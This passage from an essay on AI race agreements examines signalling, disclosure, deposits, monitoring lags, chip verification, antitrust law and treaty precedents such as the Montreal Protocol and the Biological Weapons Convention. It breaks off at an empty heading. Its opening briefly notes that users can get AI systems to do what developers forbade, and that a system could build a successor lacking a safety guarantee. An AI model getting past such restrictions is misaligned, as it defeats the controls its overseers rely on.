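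Some of the measures could become foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of attacking. These would deal with both obstacles, since a more powerful or more aggressive government still could not attack. But users can often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden. Adversaries would also have to be sure that no secret systems existed. Ordinary scientific research could lead to new weapons, and a system with the guarantee could help build a successor without it. A guarantee that passed from each system to the next would make it harder to correct mistakes.

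Patell and Guest think no single near-term measure would be enough, but several together might be. Combining them helps less if one event could defeat several at once. A determined president with a friendly Congress could replace officials, rewrite model specifications and relax oversight within a year, but would find it harder to recover chips held abroad.

### Proof and silence

A party can do without a costly signal if it has evidence that others can check, such as an investor contract or board minutes. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people with such evidence may reveal everything voluntarily. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this full unraveling in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023).

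Suppose five laboratories have a 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% chance of breaking an agreement. Each knows its own figure, can prove it, and wants its rivals to believe it is as low as possible. Rivals know the five figures but not which laboratory has which.

1. If all five stay silent, rivals assume the average of 30% for each. The laboratories at 10% and 20% do better by proving their figures.
2. The average for the other three is 40%, so the laboratory at 30% speaks up too.
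3. The average for the last two is 45%, so the laboratory at 40% does the same.

Only the laboratory at 50% has nothing to gain from disclosure, and its silence gives it away.

The process stops early if proof is burdensome. Suppose a laboratory offers proof only if doing so lowers its apparent risk by more than 12 points. The laboratories at 10% and 20% still disclose, but the one at 30% would lower its apparent risk by only 10 points, so it stays silent with the two worst. The process may not even start if rivals need to be only two-thirds confident in a laboratory, because they are already 70% confident in each one when all are silent.

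Silence is also weaker evidence against a party if an honest party may have no proof to offer. This is likely to be common with motives, which, unlike safety tests, often leave no result that others can examine. A laboratory seeking a lead can then stay silent and be mistaken for an honest one that has no proof.

Observers may not draw the right conclusions either. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) compared verifiable and unverifiable messages in a laboratory experiment. Participants responded broadly as theory predicted, but not all to the predicted degree.

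A party with good evidence may still not want others to know everything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the other side would use full information to offer the party the worst terms it would accept. The ability to disclose evidence can then leave the party worse off, in some equilibria, than having no evidence. For instance, a government that knew the minimum a laboratory would accept to stay in an agreement could offer no more than that.

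A party can also reveal the truth selectively to its own advantage. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each move by its worst possible result. Its opponent truthfully reveals how it would respond to one of those moves, which makes that move look safer. The cautious player then chooses it, and the opponent gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

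### Disclosure on condition that nobody exploits it

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries about to go to war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know how strong Country 2 is. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is unlikely to be strong, it offers too small a share of the territory, and Country 2 fights if it is strong. Inspectors could prevent the war by confirming Country 2's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is Country 2's weak point.

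Suppose Country 1 would gain 2 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong place. At even odds, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. If an inspection revealed the right place, it could attack and gain 2 for certain. Country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection, although it would like to show Country 1 that it is strong.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, Country 2 admits inspectors only if Country 1 has already bound itself not to exploit what they find. In their model, each party chooses a device that determines what it will reveal and do, depending on the other parties' devices. If all the devices match, the parties disclose their information and carry out the agreed actions. If one party chooses a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome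 that each party expects to be at least as good as being punished, including an efficient outcome, in which no party could do better without another doing worse.

If two parties each wait for the other to disclose first, they could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a version of this problem in which the parties are computer programs that read each other's code. They avoid the endless wait by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. When the programs simulate each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates unconditionally, and ends there. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, it can expect to gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

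DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough for this. A party would have to prove that the code it had shared controlled its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment to read each other's code, and that the environment could delete its contents if a copy tried to leak a secret. AI laboratories could approximate this with an inspector who reported only whether each laboratory had complied with a limit. But parties that could bind themselves this firmly would have less need to know each other's motives, since even two parties seeking the lead could commit to mutual restraint.

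### When one act fits several motives

Rivals have to work out why a developer has made a sacrifice. The AI companies' training pauses in 2026 and their pledges to admit outside evaluators could signal their motives, but a company might pause because it fears a disaster, wants to avoid a lawsuit, needs to repair a flawed system or hopes to impress a regulator.

An act is evidence of a motive only to the extent that parties with other motives would be less likely to do the same. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be an assurance type or a lead-seeking type. If 80% of assurance types and 60% of lead-seekers would pause after an accident, a pause raises the rival's confidence that the developer is an assurance type from 50% to only 57%. If 40% of assurance types but only 5% of lead-seekers would give their best safety methods to competitors, doing so raises that confidence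 from 50% to 89%. Sharing the methods is therefore much better evidence than pausing, even though most assurance types would not share them.

Patell and Guest give two examples of signals that are hard to read. Research on making AI systems follow their specifications costs money, but developers and governments would want to pay for it anyway, so it is weak evidence of their intentions towards rivals. New rules for secret AI weapons programs might show a commitment to oversight, but they might also be a sign that such weapons are close.

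Different actions can test different explanations of a developer's motives. A developer that fears disaster has reason to share its safety methods, because it benefits when its competitors become safer, but one that only wants to slow them down lacks that reason. A developer protecting its market is unlikely to support a rule that binds the largest companies and exempts newcomers. One that mainly wants a good reputation has little reason to keep holding back after the public has lost interest.

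Observers also differ in which signals they believe. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested signals of resolve on members of Israel's parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible. But members varied widely in how credible they found the signals, depending on their foreign policy views rather than their military or political experience. A developer therefore needs to know which motive its rival suspects. If the rival thinks the developer is protecting its market, another pause will do little to change the rival's mind, but the developer's support for exempting newcomers might.

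## Terms and monitoring for signatories with different motives

Rivals who cannot prove their motives can still agree on terms that would keep either type of party within the limit. Such terms reduce the gain from a breach or increase the gain from restraint.

### A deposit forfeited on a breach

Suppose each developer in the running example again leaves a deposit with a third party, but now loses it whenever inspectors catch it racing, even if its rival is racing too. The expected forfeit is the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection, so a deposit of 5 and a 20% chance of detection give an expected forfeit of 1.

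When the expected forfeit is 1, a lead-seeking developer gets 5 − 1 = 4 from racing alone, the same as from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium whatever the developers' types. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival races gets 2 − 1 = 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the expected forfeit is above 2, racing against a racing rival yields less than 0, so restraint is each type's best action whatever the other developer does.

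| Expected forfeit | Confidence in its rival that an assurance type needs | Confidence in its rival that a lead-seeking type needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Races at any level |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% |
| More than 2 | None | None |

If the expected forfeit is above 2, neither developer needs to know the other's motive. The drafters still have to estimate how strong the temptation to race could be. If a developer would get 7 from racing while the other does not, only an expected forfeit above 3 would always restrain it. But the drafters need only one upper limit on that temptation for all the signatories, which is easier to estimate than each signatory's motive.

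The required forfeit falls by half if the money goes to a rival that kept to the limit. For example, with an expected forfeit of 1.2, a developer whose rival races gets 1.2 by holding back and 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 by racing. But this gives each developer a reason to accuse the other falsely.

Inspectors also make honest mistakes. If they catch 30% of breaches but wrongly accuse 5% of compliant developers, racing raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 25 percentage points. The deposit must then be more than 8 to deter racing, and compliant developers lose about 0.4 on average. They would still sign, since the remaining 3.6 is better than the 2 they get from mutual racing.

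### How long a breach stays hidden

Laboratories use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their pacing model as a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, which are also the only ones that earn profits or create danger. Cheating then works as follows:

1. A firm that has been advancing at the safe speed, g, secretly speeds up to the maximum speed of 1.
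2. For a time L, its rival sees only models from before the breach and keeps to the safe speed.
3. By the time the rival notices, the cheat is ahead by L(1 − g).
4. The rival now races too, but both are at full speed, so it never closes the gap. The cheat earns more than it would have in an open race, until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(r − α + β + λ), where k = r − α + βg + λ,

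times the firm's current profit. As before, r is the discount rate, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's. For firm A in the earlier example, joint pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. The longest lag at which pacing survives is the one that makes cheating and pacing equally valuable.

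| Pair of firms | Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| Two like A | Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| Two like A | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Two like A | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Two like A | 1.0 or more | Pacing survives at any lag |
| Two like C | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Firm C loses more than A does when a rival advances, which made it a reliable partner when each firm could see the other's speed. But C also gains more from a head start, so it keeps to an agreement only if the reporting lag is much shorter than A would require. Inspectors for an agreement between A and C would have to report quickly enough to deter C.

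Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag in detecting breaches by admitting an "embedded evaluator", such as the testing organisation METR, to track their internal research. Earlier detection can only help here, because it reduces the cheat's head start, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* learning sooner that a rival had stopped sometimes made stopping harder.

The time available to respond to a breach can also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that countries keep adding chips during a pause, doubling their computing power every six months. In his example, a country six months behind that secretly resumes development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would need more intensive monitoring to catch the breach in time.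 Gan finds that an agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

| Conditions in Gan's example | How long an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

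Gan examines a scenario in which the pause is meant to last five years. His figures depend on assumed payoffs and are only illustrative, but they suggest that negotiators should also limit the stock of chips, or plan for monitoring to improve throughout the pause.

### Side payments and linked issues

An agreement can also require one party to pay a tempted party to comply. Suppose an assurance type pays a lead-seeking rival 1.5 for each round the rival holds back. The lead-seeker then gets 5.5 from restraint, compared with 5 from racing alone. The assurance type gets 2.5, more than the 2 it would get if both raced. Any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both at least as well off as without the deal.

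Unlike a deposit, such a payment makes signatories' motives matter more. An assurance type would hold back even without the payment, but has a reason to pose as a lead-seeker to collect it.

Negotiators can instead link the agreement to other issues, so that a country caught breaching it loses something it values elsewhere. If a country would lose a chip-supply arrangement worth 5 when caught, and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is 2.5, enough to deter either type in the running example. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions followed a similar principle. The threat works only if the other side would end the arrangement, which probably benefits it too.

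### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader that pays a laggard to stay out of a race may lose its reason to keep paying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, examines whether sharing technology would work better. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they are not building weapons.

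In the model, each of two states can fund research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting benefit for the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. The laggard could therefore keep the deal mainly for the technology, and the leader mainly to stay ahead.

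In one numerical example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard's chance of winning is high enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader doesn't fear a race enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a laggard would keep doing research no matter how far behind it fell. If those advances are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race, and if they are worth too much, no gap can prevent one.

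Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 per period to 1, the deal fails however large or small the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would accept it even when close behind, but the leader now has too little to lose from a race to agree.

Paying cash can fail where sharing technology works, because the laggard falls further behind while the leader is paying it. Eventually the laggard could not compete even if it tried, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes research earlier, the leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails from the start. A single large payment also fails, since the laggard can take it and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, though in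 other cases only cash works.

Technology sharing can also continue when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it may have little reason to if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the deal requires it to share one on a fixed schedule. That deal always carries some risk of collapse, because when the leader shares nothing, the laggard cannot tell whether it has been unlucky and has nothing left to share or is hiding a discovery.

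The technology a leader shares could itself be dangerous. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of the studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made this less likely. An AI leader would have to choose technology that is useful to the laggard but does not help it much towards the capabilities the agreement covers.

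### How many parties will join

Good terms do not constrain a rival that never signs. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside party can enforce. In both of its models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of research on climate agreements, reports that at most three countries join a treaty in a standard version of the problem. To see why, suppose there are ten countries, and each unit of emissions cut by any of them is worth 1 to every country. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2, so a country acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members cut the amount that is best for them jointly, which is three units each if there are three members and ten each if there are ten.

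| Members of the treaty | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each country gets 9.5. Each would get far more under a treaty of ten countries, but would do better still by leaving while the other nine continued.

A minimum-participation clause can remove this temptation. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten countries join, a country that stays out gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, so it joins and gets 50. But if one country did stay out, the other nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without it and only 9.5 by abandoning the treaty. A country that expects them to drop the clause will therefore stay out.

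The number of parties is more favourable for AI, because a few companies and two governments matter most. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when their shared stake is large and there are few of them.

Weaker terms can also attract more signatories, a result that Harstad discusses under the heading "modesty may pay". The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the International Plant Protection Convention, which had 81 signatories and no minimum number, but was weaker than regional agreements on the same subject. In an AI agreement, modest terms may bring in a reluctant laboratory but not slow anyone enough to matter.

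The length of an agreement also affects participation. A country that invests in clean technology before negotiations can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a stricter limit. Countries that expect this pressure invest too little, a result economists call the hold-up problem. A laboratory might likewise delay safety research if it expected its progress to lead to a tighter limit in the next round of talks. A long agreement reduces the problem, but nobody knows what the right limit will be decades from now.

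Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that the hold-up problem can encourage countries to join an environmental agreement. Only large coalitions choose long agreements. If a country stays out, the others sign a short agreement in the hope that it will join later, and everyone invests too little in the meantime, which makes staying out less attractive. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that this incentive disappears if countries can cheaply buy clean technology that works quickly, because hold-up then no longer matters.

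Harstad's main models treat countries as identical, so all these difficulties arise even among parties with the same motives.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals can gain from joint safety research, but it could also help one of them compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers. Joint work might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

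| Area | What makes sharing safer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims instead of uncovering new abilities | Inspectors may learn about hardware and its weaknesses, or a rival may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Safety protocols and standards | They mostly record what all parties already know | A party may shape a standard to its own advantage |
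| Shared software and computing power | Some testing tools reveal little | The same resources can support capability research |
| Methods for evaluating models | Tests for false or biased output reveal few secrets | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities may also help to improve it |

They judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. This is expert judgement about risks, which the paper does not weigh against the benefits of each kind of cooperation. Rivals have also shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

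### Verification proposals in 2025 and 2026

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on controlling specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into three parts: stopping prohibited work in monitored facilities, bringing newly made chips into those facilities, and finding hidden chips.

They consider the first two feasible with existing methods. Inspectors could monitor chips and cut the power if doubts remained. New chips are easy to track because the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

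Monitoring is weakest at finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres covers facilities holding only 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, detection will be the first part of monitoring to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on monitored facilities than on hidden ones.

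Other researchers are less confident about monitored facilities as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough for governance, including chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules. This need not contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, since cutting power to data centres requires none of these tools. But governments would find it hard to accept an agreement that can verify compliance only by shutting them down.

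Newer work addresses some of the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, so that rivals would not have to agree on a processor they both trust. Inspectors would still need methods to determine from this evidence whether the cluster had complied. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, which matter because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Inspectors might be able to monitor such research because testing ideas requires computing power and few people can currently advance the frontier.

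### Compliance without trust

Inspectors can observe what a developer does, but not why. Compliance also reveals less about motives when the terms are more effective. If the expected forfeit is above 2, both types comply, so a rival that was 50% confident of facing an assurance type is still only 50% confident after years of perfect compliance. This becomes a problem when the agreement ends or the deposit loses its value, because the parties may know no more about each other's motives than when they signed.

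Inspection also exposes secrets, a harm that Gan's example omits because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In his example, doubling the cost of monitoring prevents an agreement, so exposing secrets would also prevent one if the harm were as large as the original cost. Governments can limit what inspectors see, as they did in the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights only with sensors of an agreed resolution, but such limits make breaches easier to hide.

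### Competition law

Competition law is an obstacle for laboratories but not for governments. In both America and Europe, it restricts agreements between competitors that limit output or innovation, and a joint slowdown is such an agreement. The tools described above make the legal problem worse because cartels also monitor their members, compensate reluctant ones and punish those that break the agreement. A regulator could therefore mistake a well-designed safety agreement for a cartel, or a cartel could present itself as a safety agreement.

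A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the United States Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that banned members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that antitrust law does not let competitors defend such a ban by arguing that competition is harmful.

In 2000, the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because consumers and the environment would benefit. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause in AI development would have a similar purpose to the washing machine agreement, but the companies would be agreeing to hold back a technology, as the carmakers did.

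Laboratories can reduce the legal risk by asking a government to impose the limit or grant an exemption. Either would also give them an enforcer, which they lack on their own. But they would have to persuade officials, and competitors outside the agreement, that they were not simply protecting their market.

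## What treaties and industry codes joined for mixed reasons show

Members of an agreement often behave better than outsiders, but this doesn't prove that the agreement changed their behaviour. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are assurance types and the other 50 are lead-seekers, and that 90% of assurance types and 10% of lead-seekers show restraint whether or not they sign. If 40 assurance types and 10 lead-seekers sign, 74% of signatories will show restraint, compared with 26% of the rest. The gap is 48 percentage points, even though signing changed nobody's behaviour.

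Political scientists say that such an agreement screens, because it attracts parties that would have complied anyway. An agreement constrains if signing changes how a party behaves. Screening can still be useful. In this example, a rival could be 74% confident that a signatory would hold back, compared with 50% for a developer picked at random. An assurance type needs 67% confidence to hold back itself, so the signature could be enough to persuade it.

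### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. The promise is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes countries that break it. A government might sign because it believes in open markets, wants to reassure investors or seeks good standing with the IMF.

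In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed a promise not to restrict payments did so in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for other countries. After Simmons adjusted for economic conditions and the time since a country's last restriction, the gap was about 18 points (69% for signatories and 87% for others). It peaked at 27 points two years after the last restriction and almost disappeared after six. She concluded that governments kept the promise because they wanted to protect their reputation with investors. They were also more likely to break it when their neighbours restricted payments, much as conditional cooperators stop contributing when others do.

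von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it, since those who choose it may differ from those who refuse. Countries that later signed Article VIII had begun to change about four years earlier, when the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions.

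Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign together with the later decisions of signatories and non-signatories to restrict payments. Her model allowed for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to liberal policies. Among signatories, she found that the unmeasured influences that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for these influences, she found that signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and by almost nothing after that.

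Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise would harm a government, one that doesn't intend to keep it has a reason not to sign. Governments may also remove restrictions early because they are preparing to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change.

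They also criticised von Stein's statistics. One of her variables marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly, and her kind of model can't produce reliable estimates from a variable like that. When they removed the correction for selection and kept the rest of her model, the effect a year after the last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the difference between her estimate and the original therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time.

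Simmons and Hopkins then matched new signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. The pairs were also similar in many other ways, including membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, which Simmons and Hopkins used as signs of a government's will to liberalise. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's figure of 13. About a third of the signatories had no good match, and matching can't remove differences that nobody measured.

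All three analyses find that signing had some effect in the first years, when a government was most likely to reverse its reforms, but the evidence for a lasting effect is weak. A later study co-written by Warren finds that compliance with Article VIII also depended partly on whether the executive had shifted to the left or right since signing. The Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years of Simmons's data, although it was bound by Article VIII throughout.

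A country that opens its payments system alone can still attract investors, whereas a developer that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in the running example. So Article VIII is probably easier to keep than an AI agreement. But its admission process could work for AI too. If developers had to show that they already complied before joining, membership would be better evidence of their conduct than a signature is.

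### Promises that ask for little

High compliance can also mean that the members promised very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without much enforcement. They compare this finding to that of a school board member who favours cuts to music funding. She counts about as many mistakes at school concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, as in a rival district that made no cuts. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

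They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually increases the temptation to cheat, so it needs a stronger punishment. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

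Many arms treaties were shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The two governments could have had entirely different motives and still complied, because the treaty let them build most of what they had already planned.

The regulation of oil tankers shows how enforcement can support a more demanding rule. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which reduced the need to discharge oily water. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became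 almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

Downs and colleagues' argument depends on estimating what states would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the cold war, though the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They also think new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has.

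A shallow AI agreement would reveal little about its signatories' motives. If every laboratory already tested its models before release, a lead-seeker could keep a promise to test them as easily as an assurance type could. Rivals would learn which type a laboratory was only when the agreement began to slow it down.

### Governments that sign and go on torturing

Governments may also join a treaty that they intend to break. Some dictatorships have joined the United Nations Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, and continued to torture. Hollyer and Rosendorff argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011) that they do so to intimidate their domestic opponents.

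The convention makes it easier to prosecute torturers after they lose power, so signing is riskier for a dictator who might fall. Suppose a dictator would lose 10 from being prosecuted and gain 3 from frightening the opposition. He signs if he has a 10% chance of losing power, because his expected loss is 1, but not if he has a 50% chance, because his expected loss is then 5. A dictator who signs and openly goes on torturing therefore shows the opposition that he expects to stay in power.

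The signal works only if its audience knows that the dictator never meant to comply, as an earlier draft of the paper, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Dictators, Torture Conventions, and Signaling* (2010), makes explicit. The political scientist James Vreeland offers a different explanation on his blog, Vreelander (2010). Dictatorships that allow several parties face more open dissent, and so torture more, but those parties also have enough power to demand small concessions, such as joining the convention.

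A signature followed by torture could therefore be a threat to the opposition or a concession to it. Hollyer and Rosendorff predict that regimes that sign will last longer and face less opposition, and report evidence for both predictions. But dictators who were already secure may simply have been more willing to sign.

The case is weak evidence about mutual restraint, since governments don't torture in order to keep up with other governments that do. It is more relevant to what others can infer from a signature. A laboratory might likewise join an agreement mainly to influence investors or regulators, and its rivals would then learn little from its joining.

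### Ozone and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention both brought together parties with different motives. Members largely complied with the Protocol, but the Soviet Union violated the Convention on an enormous scale.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| What members limit | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | The development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons |
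| How others can detect a breach | Production and trade figures, and measurements of the atmosphere | No routine inspections |
| What a party risks | Losing trade in the chemicals with members if it stays out | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |
| Help for members | A fund for poorer countries, agreed in 1990 | No comparable fund |

The American government had a strong reason of its own to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its environmental agency estimated that cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In terms of the running example, such a country would show restraint even if its rival raced.

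The chemical companies had other motives. DuPont, the largest producer, expected regulation at home and preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors. It could also hope to sell substitutes at higher prices. When it supported international limits in 1986, some European officials and producers suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and were using the environment as an excuse to take over the market. Later histories found that DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, so it probably had no secret head start.

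China and India were reluctant to pay to fix ozone depletion, which richer countries had mostly caused. They joined the Montreal Protocol after its members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The treaty's trade restrictions gave every country another reason to join, because countries outside it would lose access to members' markets and supplies. Governments that feared skin cancer, companies that wanted to sell substitutes and countries that wanted money from the fund could therefore all support the treaty.

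Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite economists who argued that producers were already prepared to make the cuts it required, and point out that most of the reductions came before countries had ratified it. This is a fair criticism of the original agreement, which required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. But the members then agreed to eliminate them, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. Cheaper substitutes made this much easier. The treaty may have helped bring about those substitutes, since it assured companies of a market for them.

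Monitoring has also exposed at least one serious breach, and detecting it did not require knowing why the producers had cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, had risen since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

With biological weapons, other countries could see much less. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. His advisers thought they added little to a country that had nuclear weapons, and worried that poorer states might acquire them cheaply. The treaty therefore required little change from the United States, because the government had already decided to end the program it prohibited.

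Complying with the Biological Weapons Convention would have required a large change in Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret weapons program through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

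Soviet motives remain less clear than Soviet conduct. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding a program. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they may have been afraid of falling behind. Or they may have believed the Americans had given up an advantage, and wanted it for themselves. Alibek joined the program after the leaders had decided to expand it, so he is a better witness to what its scientists believed than to why the leaders acted.

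Inspections would have made it harder for a government that wanted an advantage to cheat, and they could have reassured a frightened one that the Americans had stopped. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would put commercial and defence secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats.

An agreement on AI could resemble either the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol. Large data centres are easier to detect than biological weapons laboratories, but much of the research on algorithms looks the same whether or not it breaks a limit, just as weapons research can look like vaccine research. AI developers also lack the substitutes that made the Montreal Protocol affordable. DuPont could sell another refrigerant, but a developer that stopped building more capable systems might have nothing equally valuable to sell.

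### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

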